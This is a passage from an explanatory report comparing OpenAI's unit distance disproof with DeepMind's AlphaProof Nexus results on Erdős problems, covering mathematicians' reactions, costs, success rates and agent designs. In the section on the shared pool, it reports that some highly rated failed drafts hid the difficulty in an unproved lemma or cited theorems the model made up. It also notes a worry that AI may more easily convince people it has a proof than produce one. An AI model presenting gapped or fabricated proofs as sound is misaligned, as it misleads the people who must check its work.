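3. Try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded.

The first hint, to look for a disproof rather than a proof, is only one bit of information, but it is surprising because most people believed the conjecture. The third hint came from Sawin, who thought it would have taken an expert much of the way but probably not to the end. Gowers guessed that an expert would need considerably more help to find Guth and Katz's proof. If so, AI may have an advantage on problems that experts could solve with a short sequence of hints, without yet being able to match the best human proofs. Gowers admitted that he was "speculating wildly".

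The experience of Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at Toronto, suggests that the problem was harder than the three hints make it look. He had tried to build a counterexample from number fields at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, so he already had the first two hints. He thought of letting the degree increase, but found that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He also had to consider how big the primes and the box should be and how far the primes should split. He thinks it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His failure shows that the first two hints were not enough, but he had worked on the problem only briefly, so it does not show that the third would have been insufficient.

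Despite his relief, Gowers thought highly of the paper. If a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the field's most prestigious journal, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Gowers also bet that progress would continue and that AI would soon solve problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

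### Why nobody had found it

Bloom listed four things that a mathematician would have needed in order to find the construction:

- significant time to spend on the conjecture;
- a serious intention to disprove it, although Erdős had repeatedly said it was true;
- enough faith in generalizing the grid to other number fields to explore them at length;
- enough knowledge of class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, to see that the necessary towers exist.

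Mathematicians had good reasons to believe the conjecture. Besides Erdős's opinion, they had some evidence for it. OpenAI mentions work by Jiří Matoušek, and by Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann, showing that for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, in a certain sense, the conjecture holds. Ordinary distance is an exception because the circle is closely connected with multiplication of complex numbers.

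Sawin explained why someone with the third might still have given up. The natural way to generalize Erdős's argument is to fix a larger number field and take more and more of its points. But by the prime number theorem for such fields, primes become sparser at the same rate in every field, so the calculation gives Erdős's bound again. A mathematician who tried a field of degree 4 and then one of degree 8 would have seen no improvement and no reason to go on. The improvement appears only when the degree tends to infinity while the primes stay bounded. Sawin's account also explains why Tsimerman's first attempt, which used fields of bounded degree, made no progress.

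Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, believed that if the experts who studied the AI's solution had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had spent as much time on the search, they would have found one. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. Alon, by contrast, stressed that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed. Both can be right if most of those researchers were trying to prove the conjecture, as Bloom thought likely.

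Litt concluded from this kind of explanation that if a well-known problem stayed open because specialists were wrong about the answer, or did not know the right neighbouring field, then specialization had "cost us some high-quality science". He contrasted mathematicians, who choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, with AI systems, whose best autonomous results had come from "trawling through entire problem lists". He thought this trawling vastly increased the attention that problems receive. DeepMind's run through 353 Erdős statements fits his description closely, though Litt was writing about AI mathematics in general. He was less sure what trawling could do in fields like his own, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where well-known problems usually need new theory.

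A later discovery gives some support to the view that the construction was within reach. Tao describes an intermediate version, found with Anthropic's model Mythos, that gives n^(1+c/log log log n) unit distances. It uses fields that contain many square roots and needs much less number theory. It lets both the degree and the number of primes grow, so it lies between Erdős's grid and OpenAI's towers. Tao could easily imagine humans or AI finding this version first and then improving it to the full result. However, whoever found it already knew that the conjecture was false.

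### What the disproof taught mathematicians

Bloom asked whether mathematicians understood discrete geometry better after the disproof, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people had suspected. But it contains no powerful new geometric tools or unexpected structural results, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Bloom's surprise "was dampened slightly" when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that the construction was a natural, though difficult, generalization of Erdős's.

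Support for the "yes" came within a week, on 27 May, when Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) used number fields of growing degree to refute another well-known conjecture in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. The conjecture was that, for any finite set A of numbers, at least one of two counts must be close to the square of the size of A: the number of different sums of two elements, or the number of different products. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, …, n have few sums but many products, while the powers of 2 have few products but many sums. Bloom and colleagues found arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than that square by a fixed power of the size of A. Tao groups this construction with the unit distance one as examples of "vertical amplification", the technique of raising the degree of the field.

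Gasarch wrote about this result on 7 June in a parody of his earlier post. He wrote on Computational Complexity (2026) that the work seemed to be mostly human, because if an AI had done it, "they wouldn't hide it, they'd brag about it". He was also pleased to report that the human proof was readable.

The "moderated" part of Bloom's answer has also held up. In his comment, Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to either the problem that Guth and Katz had nearly solved or unit distances in three dimensions. For the first problem, the advantage from each prime is too small to outweigh the losses from the larger field. The gap below the upper bound of n^(4/3) also remains wide. Tao points out that this bound is the best possible if a parabola replaces the unit circle, so lowering it requires a property that the circle has and the parabola lacks, which a construction like OpenAI's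 does not supply.

### Concerns about credit and reactions from outside

Wood objected that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. She wrote that when a human author leaves out such work, colleagues assume that the author did not know it, but that this assumption makes little sense for a model that is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work". The proof relies on ideas that Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had published, and Wang asked whether they had expected an AI to derive headline results from their papers, possibly with large financial consequences. He called for more attention to the "implicit social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies.

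Wood also worried about false proofs. The announcement showed one success but none of the times an AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. She expected that it would often be easier for AI to convince people it had a proof than to produce a correct one. Nine experts were willing to look closely at the unit distance disproof because the problem was famous and the argument short. A long proof of an obscure theorem would have trouble finding even one such reader.

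The mathematician Michael Harris did not dispute the mathematics, but he thought even these comments did not go far enough. In Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, he complained that nine prominent mathematicians had missed a chance to speak about the politics of AI in a week when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought Wang had come closest, and noted that Gowers had mentioned the environmental harm only in a parenthesis.

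Gasarch, whom OpenAI had not recruited, reached many of the same judgements as the nine. He agreed that the problem was well known and the proof readable, and thought a counterexample less impressive than a proof would have been. He suggested that the result might be a "perfect storm", an interesting problem that happened to have a counterexample that could be found with known mathematics, and that nothing like it might happen again for a while. He also thought it possible that AI would keep solving problems that mathematicians care about, and OpenAI's ten further results in August were evidence for this second possibility.

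Gasarch described the proof as "AI-generated" rather than only "AI-assisted" because he trusted Alon and colleagues, so his view on that point is not independent evidence. Gary Marcus argued that it was only "AI-assisted". In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), he called the result "clearly impressive" but urged scepticism, and shared a list of limitations from the computer scientist Cal Newport.

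Tao's post is the most useful reaction from outside the group because he worked through the constructions and rebuilt them with as little number theory as he could. He wrote that the result "came as some surprise". The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that he had warned in a talk at Stanford of "proof indigestion", where AI produces proofs faster than people can understand and explain them. His test for a complete solution was whether someone could give a talk about it and answer questions. By July the unit distance disproof easily passed that test, since Alon and colleagues, Bloom and Tao had all written expositions of it, but few theorems attract that many people willing to explain them.

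## What mathematicians said about AlphaProof Nexus

OpenAI announced its disproof with signed opinions from nine mathematicians, but DeepMind published no such opinions with its paper. Outside opinion on AlphaProof Nexus instead comes from comment threads, a later paper on testing AI systems, a commentary in *Science* and a statement written for journalists.

| Mathematician | Date in 2026 | Comment | Connection |
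|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Bloom | By early June | Suggested another reading of "density" for problem 741(i); generalized the proof for problem 138 | Runs the catalogue; co-wrote OpenAI's companion paper |
| Ben Green | By May | The real-valued version of his problem 57 was not the intended challenge | Posed the problem |
| Bloom, with Tom Adamczewski | August or later | The 353 statements were not chosen for their interest | Proposed a test of his own |
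| Johannes Schmitt | 8 October | Some real progress, but much less relevant than later AI proofs | Leads a project to which Gergely Bérczi, one of the DeepMind authors, contributed |

The list is probably incomplete, because mathematicians also discuss new results on social media and on Zulip, the chat server of the Lean community.

### Comments on single proofs

In the threads on Bloom's site, readers treated the agent's proofs much as they would a colleague's. They looked for earlier work, asked whether the statement was the right one and tried to extend the arguments. Several comments made the results seem less significant. One reader pointed out that Erdős and Sárközy's own construction nearly answered two parts of problem 12, and another traced the answer to problem 846 to a 2024 paper.

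Bloom's comment on problem 138 was more encouraging. He immediately extended the argument and asked what it could prove with more than two colours. The agent had shown that a new number can never be blocked in both colours. With three colours, each new number therefore has at least two colours available, but it is not obvious how to use the extra choice. Mathematicians rarely ask such a question about an argument they consider worthless, though Bloom did not call the result important.

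To their credit, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported several of these comments in their own paper, including unflattering ones, but this also means they chose which comments most readers would see. Their selection matters less than it would with general opinions, because anyone with the right training can check whether a construction from 1970 solves the problem. The threads are good evidence of what individual proofs are worth but much weaker evidence about the system, since nobody there was trying to judge how it would do on other problems.

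### Bloom and Alon in August

Bloom had helped DeepMind's researchers find the right version of problem 741(i) and had written about the unit distance disproof for OpenAI. His later paper with Adamczewski is therefore a useful guide to how he ranked the results.

Adamczewski and Bloom begin with "several recent examples" of AI systems solving open problems. They list three in a footnote, which does not include AlphaProof Nexus. The three are the unit distance disproof, the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. This conjecture is about when a map defined by polynomials has an inverse also defined by polynomials. Levent Alpöge presented the counterexample on 19 July and said he had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

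The omission is only a hint, since a footnote of examples need not be complete. But a lack of interest in Erdős problems cannot explain it, because the footnote includes OpenAI's ten results, several of which concern such problems. Bloom's separate list of exceptional solutions also contains none of DeepMind's nine.

Before the unit distance announcement, Bloom had been surprised by how little the companies were achieving with his catalogue. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups had all given it a lot of attention, he told Quanta Magazine, yet most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using models that anyone could buy access to. The magazine's reporter wrote that this changed on 20 May, the day of OpenAI's announcement, and mentioned DeepMind's nine results but did not treat them as part of the change.

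By August, Bloom was more worried about amateurs. People without much mathematical background were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages, with proofs that AI had found, checked and written up. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. Even Liam Price, whose work with GPT-5.4 Pro led to the solution of problem 1196, said he did not know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he obtained.

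DeepMind's nine proofs avoid most of this trouble. They are short, a compiler has checked them, and team members understood them well enough to write them out in ordinary language. They required far less effort from Bloom's community than a 200-page paper of uncertain correctness would have.

Noga Alon, who also co-wrote OpenAI's companion paper, told the magazine that AI models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". He estimated that he had solved a few dozen of Erdős's problems himself, but he no longer works on them because he sees "no point anymore" now that AI solves them too. He expected many good mathematicians, perhaps most, to use AI.

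Wouter van Doorn reacted in almost the opposite way. He works for a customer service company, once nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, and is one of the most active commenters on Bloom's site. He thinks language models are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but he still enjoys simplifying and generalizing what they produce. He compared himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and has no use for a machine that plays it better.

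Neither man was talking about AlphaProof Nexus in particular, but Alon's decision shows that a result can matter to mathematicians even if the theorem is minor. Someone who would work on an Erdős problem for the pleasure of solving it first has less reason to start if a company can run an agent on every formalized problem on the list.

Alon also noted that several first-rate mathematicians had left universities for AI companies, partly for the money and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". On the day he received the Fields Medal in July, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had been one of the nine who assessed the company's proof in May. If many others follow him, it will be harder to find a leading expert who can judge an AI result and has no stake in it.

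### Publication in *Science*

The central claims of DeepMind's paper did not change between its first version and the peer-reviewed one in *Science*. Zhang's report on the journal version gives the same counts of solved problems and the same finding about the simplest agent.

Acceptance by *Science* is a favourable judgement mainly of the system. The journal covers all the sciences, and its editors can find a new method of searching for proofs interesting even if none of the theorems would get into a leading mathematics journal. Gowers, by contrast, was judging the theorem and its proof when he wrote that he would have recommended OpenAI's proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

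The commentary that *Science* ran beside the paper declared that the era of AI in research-level mathematics had arrived. "Research-level" covers both a forgotten conjecture about an integer sequence and a question that a whole field has worked on for decades, and the DeepMind paper has many more results of the first kind. By October the commentary's claim was easy to defend, but the best evidence for it came from other systems.

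According to the Science Media Center's introduction to the statements of Schmitt and colleagues, DeepMind's researchers said AlphaProof Nexus does well in combinatorics and number theory because these fields have a large literature and their problems divide easily into smaller tasks. They considered it unrealistic, for now, to expect the system to solve problems that need new theory. This fits the proofs, which mostly combine known tools in a clever way.

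### Schmitt's verdict

Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gave a general verdict on 8 October, when the Science Media Center Germany published three experts' views of the paper. He said he was not an expert in the fields the proofs belong to, and gave his impression of how the mathematical community had reacted. His statement is therefore second-hand evidence, but it covers a wider range of opinion than his own.

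In his account, some of the solutions were real progress on small questions that people had worked on without success. Others were partial answers, and still others had parallels in the existing literature that nobody had recognized as a way to prove the result.

Schmitt did not say which solutions he meant, but the nine Erdős results fit his description. Problem 125 is the best example of real progress, since Melfi and Hasler had worked on it for years, but the answer is also partial because the upper density is still unknown. The answer to Problem 12 is partial too, and it has a close parallel in Erdős and Sárközy's 1970 paper. The categories overlap too much to turn Schmitt's description into a score.

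Schmitt called the way the researchers published their proofs exemplary, because they provided each one both as a Lean file and as a version in ordinary mathematical language that people wrote from the agent's solution. He objected that AlphaProof Nexus itself is not publicly available.

The criticism does not affect the nine proofs, which anyone can check without the system. It matters more for the other 344 statements, because outsiders have to rely on DeepMind's account of how the agent failed on them. They also cannot try the agent on their own problems. They could partly reproduce the system by building something like the basic agent around a commercial language model, but repeating the whole run would be expensive and they would still lack AlphaProof.

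Schmitt is connected to the paper through Gergely Bérczi, who is one of its authors and one of the six people who wrote the readable proofs. Aarhus University reports that Bérczi recently helped to develop ProofCouncil, a system of AI agents for mathematical research, as part of a project that Schmitt leads. Schmitt was therefore partly praising a collaborator's work, though his involvement with a similar system could also make him a tougher judge of AlphaProof Nexus. Neither influence seems to have affected his overall verdict much, because the rest of the record supports it.

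He called the paper "an interesting data point" for May 2026, but found its results much less relevant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. As an example of a more important problem, the Science Media Center mentioned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is about these equations, and AI systems had solved a special case of that problem.

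Schmitt had not yet seen OpenAI's release of 6 to 7 October, the largest batch of new proofs, when he judged that AlphaProof Nexus had fallen well behind. He said that OpenAI claimed to have solved more than 100 open problems and would probably publish the solutions soon, and the editors added a note that it had just done so.

The other two experts were Andreas Thom and Thomas Nikolaus. The Science Media Center summarized the experts' views as saying that progress was clearly visible but that the systems so far could not replace people. It added that researchers should think about data protection.

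The advice on data protection follows a recent dispute. Some mathematicians who had used AI systems in their research on the Navier–Stokes equations feared that what they typed in had contributed to the models' solution. The companies denied it. This concern hardly applies to DeepMind's Erdős results, since the problems were public and the agent started from statements in an open repository. It could apply to mathematicians who use such a system on unpublished work, as some of DeepMind's collaborators did.

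### The October release and the protests

Spektrum's *KI und Mathematik* counts 372 results in OpenAI's October release, each reportedly found by a single AI agent from a single prompt. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, puts the number at more than 350. Either figure is about forty times DeepMind's nine results.

Leading mathematicians were most impressed by a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Mathematicians have a standard estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to x, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that its error is never much larger than the square root of x, or x^0.5. The "quasi" version replaces 0.5 with some fixed exponent below 1. This claim is much weaker, but it had also resisted proof. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich said. Nobody outside the project is known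 to have praised the nine Erdős proofs so highly.

The Straits Times reports both excitement and fears for peer review, research culture and especially graduate students, who are about to enter a profession that may be changing. Some of the papers needed corrections, and OpenAI withdrew others.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release in a statement that said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that people on social media had widely mocked this. He imagined G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who recognized Ramanujan's talent, asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove his strange identities.

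The sentence would be an odd complaint about DeepMind's results, because Erdős asked for the work in eight of the nine cases and was known for paying people who did it. It would be just as odd about any of OpenAI's results that answer a question mathematicians had published as open. But a release of this size creates a great deal of work that nobody has volunteered for, because someone has to read hundreds of papers, find the mistakes and work out which ideas are new.

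DeepMind had done more of that work itself. Before the paper appeared, its researchers had posted most of the Erdős proofs on Bloom's site, where specialists could comment on them one at a time. They then wrote readable versions. OpenAI's release also included Lean checks, so the difference has more to do with quantity than with formal verification. Six people can explain nine short proofs and some longer ones in a few months, but they could not do the same for 372 papers.

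Aaronson, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, stressed that the Association's members do not speak for mathematicians in general. He was glad that mathematicians and computer scientists were pressing AI companies to behave better, both in how they deal with researchers and in how fast they develop AI. But he disagreed that the proofs were unwelcome.

Aaronson also replied to people who asked what the new results were good for. One result is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and the new one replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion measurements, ignoring constants, this would save less than one step in a trillion. Aaronson did not expect anyone to use it soon, but he was confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could do all sorts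 of new things with them, some of them practical. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are content to leave the understanding to AI as well.

### Open questions and the motive to understand

Zhang reported a worry that AI will weaken people's motivation to understand proofs. The developers' claim that even failed attempts help mathematicians only partly addresses this, because a proof sketch with a gap helps people who want to fill the gap, and fewer people may want to.

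Schmitt's comments sometimes come close to this question, but they were a reply to different complaints. Before the October release, some mathematicians had protested that companies were using open questions merely to test new models and gain publicity. Others feared that a badly written solution with little insight could hold mathematics back, presumably because a solved problem attracts less attention than an open one.

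Schmitt replied that open questions are common property and that mathematicians should not reserve them for themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks DeepMind needed permission to work on Erdős's problems, since Erdős shared them as widely as he could and Bloom put them on a public website. It does not address unreadable solutions. On those, Schmitt said he expects future models to come up with good ideas, open new lines of research and write their results clearly, but he admitted that current models are not yet very strong at any of these.

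Alon lost interest in working on Erdős problems once AI might solve them first, whereas AI gave van Doorn, who enjoys improving existing proofs, more to do. Two people are not much evidence, but the difference suggests that AI's effect on motivation may depend on what a mathematician enjoys about the work.

András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, took a position close to Schmitt's on 24 October. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admitted that he too fears for his job, but argued that many recent statements confuse such fears with the question of what mathematical research is for. He wants mathematicians to preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, not to keep problems unsolved so that they can keep working in a familiar way. He thinks the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries.

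Juhász's distinction is sound but harder to maintain in practice. Students have traditionally learned to explore mathematics by working on small open problems, the kind that AlphaProof Nexus is best at. If such problems are solved faster than people can pose new ones, students will need another way to learn this skill and another reason to learn it.

A group of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry tried to give such reasons at a meeting at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that the profession stop placing the highest value on being the first to prove a result, particularly where AI tools can produce the argument with little effort. They want departments to give credit for posing new questions, formalization work and turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable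 mathematics. They also want to keep room for contributions that do not depend on AI tools.

Under these rules, much of the credit for AlphaProof Nexus's results would go to work that the headlines left out, such as Bloom's correction of problem 741(i) and the explanation by Krenn and his co-authors of why certain states of light are impossible. Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant would keep full credit for their paper on problem 846, because the participants want to value independent proofs even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. The participants also insist that authors remain responsible for what they publish, even after formal or AI-based checking.

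Participants at Harvard CMSA suggested that, in the meantime, departments might accept research statements from job applicants that don't cover future research, presumably because it has become hard for young mathematicians to commit to three years' work on a problem when a model could solve it within a month.

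## How the two results compare on the same measures

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complained that most public evidence about AI and research mathematics does not come from controlled tests. He said that companies announce successes but not failures, that they often leave out the cost, that outsiders can't tell how much people helped, and that part of a solution may already have been in print.

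Tao was describing the field as a whole, but the four points are also a fair test of the two announcements of May 2026. They don't cover a problem's importance or how we know its proof is correct, so the table adds both.

| Measure | AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems | OpenAI on the unit distance conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 344 of 353 statements | Not disclosed |
| Cost | A few hundred dollars per proof found; total not disclosed | Not disclosed |
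| Human guidance | None reported during the search; people corrected two statements | None reported during the search; people edited the write-up |
| Overlap with earlier work | Close for problems 12 and 846, some for 26 | No earlier disproof known; builds on published number theory |
| Importance | None of Bloom's three exceptional problems | One of Bloom's three |
| Checking | Lean, with team members comparing statements to the original questions | Outside mathematicians |

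DeepMind disclosed more than OpenAI, which solved the more important problem. Bloom counts fewer than nine results for DeepMind; he and Adamczewski consider only four problems "unambiguously resolved": 26, 125, 152 and 846. They include 26 because refuting the weaker variant is a stronger result than refuting Erdős's original question. They leave out 741 because part (i) is still open if "density" means lower density.

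### Success rates

OpenAI announced one success from a collection of Erdős problems without stating how many problems the collection contained. The model's success rate would be at least 10 per cent if there were ten, but could be as low as 0.15 per cent if the collection included all of the roughly 650 open problems.

OpenAI did publish another kind of success rate, from retesting its models on the unit distance problem with varying amounts of computing. The highest was reportedly 48 per cent. But the test covers a single problem, which OpenAI chose because a model had already solved it, so it doesn't show how the model did on the rest of the collection.

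DeepMind's rate of 9 out of 353 problems, or 2.5 per cent, is close to the one or two per cent that The Decoder attributed to Tao, but the site did not say when or where he gave that estimate. Models improved quickly, so a figure from January would describe weaker systems than one from May.

The agent succeeded on 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures, or 8.9 per cent. This rate is higher partly because Gemini had picked conjectures that looked suitable for automated proof and skipped the famous ones. But it may also be too low, because any conjectures Gemini translated incorrectly stayed in the 492 even though proofs of them didn't count.

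OpenAI was more open about its failures in October than in May. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 results, a success rate of about 9 per cent. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions, so the rate for full solutions is about 6 per cent. These figures concern a later model and problems from most areas of mathematics, so they can't replace the count missing from the May announcement. But OpenAI could presumably have counted its Erdős problems in May, since it counted its attempts in October.

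### What "a few hundred dollars" buys

The price in DeepMind's paper is per problem solved, not per problem attempted. When Tsoukalas and colleagues later compared versions of their agent, they measured the cost "per successfully proven problem". They added up the cost of running the model until it found a proof and left out runs that never found one.

This makes hard problems look cheaper than they are. The simplest agent solved problem 125 in only one run out of ten, so anyone using it on such a problem should expect to pay for about nine failed runs for each success. Costs also varied widely. Problem 741(ii) cost less than $25 on average with every agent, while the most expensive agent on problem 152 cost about $1,000. These figures use Gemini's list prices and exclude AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem for the agents that could call it.

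DeepMind did not publish the total cost for all 353 statements. If each statement had cost $300, an illustrative figure, each solution would have cost about $11,800. Later work suggests that this amount is realistic. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, on much harder Erdős problems. For OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing behind each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model tried about eleven problems for each result, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per result including failures was roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

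OpenAI has not released a comparable figure for the unit distance disproof. The cost of the successful attempt alone would, like DeepMind's price, leave out the cost of failed attempts.

### Guidance and earlier literature

The two announcements are about equal on human guidance. OpenAI published the exact prompt that led to its proof, and DeepMind published the full prompt for its simplest agent, but neither released a complete record of the search. People did more to shape the questions in DeepMind's case, where they corrected two of the statements.

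Overlap with earlier literature is harder to judge because it comes in degrees. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may reproduce a solution it saw in training, or it may combine known techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Closely related work had already been published on problems 12 and 846, but the agent could still have produced its proofs without copying them. Its proof for problem 12 has an unnecessary condition, which would be odd in a copied proof. But a mathematician with the right paper at hand might have found a proof in an afternoon.

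Nobody has found a disproof of the unit distance conjecture earlier than OpenAI's. The ingredients of the disproof were already in print, but apparently nobody had applied them to this question. On this measure, OpenAI's result is the stronger of the two.

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that testing a model on open problems avoids the worst kind of overlap, since the literature contains no complete solution for the model to repeat. Problem 846, which Bloom's site listed as open, shows that this depends on how well people have searched the literature. The risk of missing an existing solution is smaller for famous problems, which many specialists have followed for years.

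### Four versions of the agent

DeepMind's researchers built four agents, which they call A to D:

- Agent A, the basic agent, runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that never see each other's work. Each copy revises its own draft in response to Lean's error messages. If a session ends without a proof, the copy adds a comment to the file about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.
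- Agent B works in the same way but can also send an unproved step to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a message that it failed.
- Agent C keeps a shared pool of unfinished drafts, and each new session starts from one of them.
- Agent D, the full-featured agent, has both AlphaProof and the shared pool.

The pool is an evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates and tries to improve them. Each candidate usually has a score, such as the running time of a program. But a proof is either finished or not, so all unfinished drafts would score the same. The researchers had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare seven drafts at a time and rank them. These rankings are used to give each draft a rating like those used in chess. The search favours drafts with high ratings but sometimes picks ones it has rarely tried.

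The researchers used agent D on all 353 statements because, when they planned the search, simpler agents had not done well on competition problems. They then ran all four agents on the nine statements D had solved. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs, each using ten copies of the model.

| Statement | A: basic | B: with AlphaProof | C: with shared pool | D: full-featured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
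| 12(i) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 12(ii) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 26 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 741(i) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 741(ii) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 846 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The basic agent solved every statement at least once, which surprised the researchers. It succeeded in 79 of its 90 runs, compared with 72 for the full-featured agent.

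Tsoukalas and colleagues concluded that the full-featured agent still has an advantage on the hardest problems, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Judging by the number of failures, the hardest statements were 125 and 152. In ten runs each, the full-featured agent succeeded five times on 125 and the basic agent once, but on 152 the full-featured agent succeeded once and the basic agent eight times. With so few runs, the difference on 125 could be chance, but the difference on 152 is harder to explain that way. The full-featured agent was also two to five times cheaper on 125 and 138, but the basic agent solved 138 every time, so 138 was not one of the hard problems. On the other problems, the full-featured agent was about half as cost-efficient as the basic agent.

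The comparison covers only statements that agent D had already solved. Nobody knows how many of the 353 statements the basic agent would have solved if it had gone first, or whether it would have solved some that D missed. This selection should have favoured D, so the basic agent's results are more impressive than they look.

The reruns also suggest that luck affected the original count. If agent D solves problem 152 only once in ten runs, it was probably fortunate to solve it the first time, and there may be statements among the 344 failures that it would solve on a second or third pass. Its success rates on the nine add up to 7.2, so one would expect a repeat of the search to recover about seven of them. (The reruns had a limit of 48 hours, while the original search stopped after a fixed number of sessions, so the true figure could be higher.)

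Most of the agent's ability seems to come from the language model. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine statements. The basic agent also solved none when the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller Gemini models and gave it 100 attempts per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a similar finding from a separate test on the OEIS conjectures, where neither a more elaborate agent nor an offline library of mathematics papers improved on a basic agent with few tools.

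The drafts from failed searches may partly explain why the shared pool helped so little. Some of the highest-rated ones hid the whole difficulty in a single unproved lemma or relied on theorems that Gemini had made up. The ranking model had instructions to mark down circular reasoning and any draft that left out the main idea. Either it missed these faults or the other drafts were even worse. If it missed them, the ratings were directing the search towards drafts that only looked close to a proof.

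### Proofs with and without a compiler

The Decoder called results like OpenAI's more impressive "in some ways" than DeepMind's, because the model had to get the whole chain of reasoning right without a compiler to check each step. It described AlphaProof Nexus as more systematic and scalable, and said it was meant to be something different, a reliable tool for everyday research.

The unit distance proof combines several parts of number theory, and one wrong step could have invalidated it. Gemini, by contrast, could submit a faulty step, read the error message and try again, for thousands of sessions if necessary.

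A compiler finds errors but does not supply ideas, and writing for it takes extra work because the model has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, often because the argument uses standard results that are missing from Mathlib. The unit distance proof may be such a case, since it needs infinite towers of number fields. OpenAI's model could cite the theorem that such towers exist, whereas DeepMind's agent might have had to prove it first.

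DeepMind's paper includes no test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problems without Lean, so it is unclear how much Lean's error messages helped.

The main argument for formal checking is that it saves other people time. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never published, and experts grade the AI systems' written solutions. For its second set of ten problems, the project tested four systems built on models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. Tao puts the cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Public models could therefore write good proofs of some research-level results without formal checking, but the project needed thirty referees to grade 39 submissions. DeepMind's agent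 worked on 353 statements, with up to 3,000 sessions for each, and the team had to examine only the few attempts that Lean accepted.

Expert referees also judge citations and writing, which Lean does not check. First Proof (2026) announced its third set of results in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for a total of $36, but only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. ProofCouncil, which Gergely Bérczi helped develop, uses the same model with much more computing. It solved nine problems for $1,888, and seven of its solutions cited earlier work adequately, but the referees still gave a third of its answers negative average scores for their writing.

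The Decoder also said that OpenAI could add Lean to its own system, and by October OpenAI had partly done so. About 42 per cent of the results in that month's release came with a complete Lean proof, although according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal in advanced mathematics, but the repairs also show how much checking a large release can leave for readers.

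The Decoder is probably right that OpenAI's model had the harder job. That makes the model more impressive, but it does not make the theorem more valuable or the proof easier to trust. Someone who wants to search hundreds of obscure problems has good reason to prefer DeepMind's method, because experts will rarely volunteer to read the results.

### A test with the same problems for every model

FrontierMath Erdős, a test that Adamczewski and Bloom published after the two announcements, addresses most of Tao's objections by fixing the conditions in advance. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures only from open problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found them.

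Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, without human help, and every failure counts. It must prove either the conjecture or its opposite in Lean, and it can spend up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

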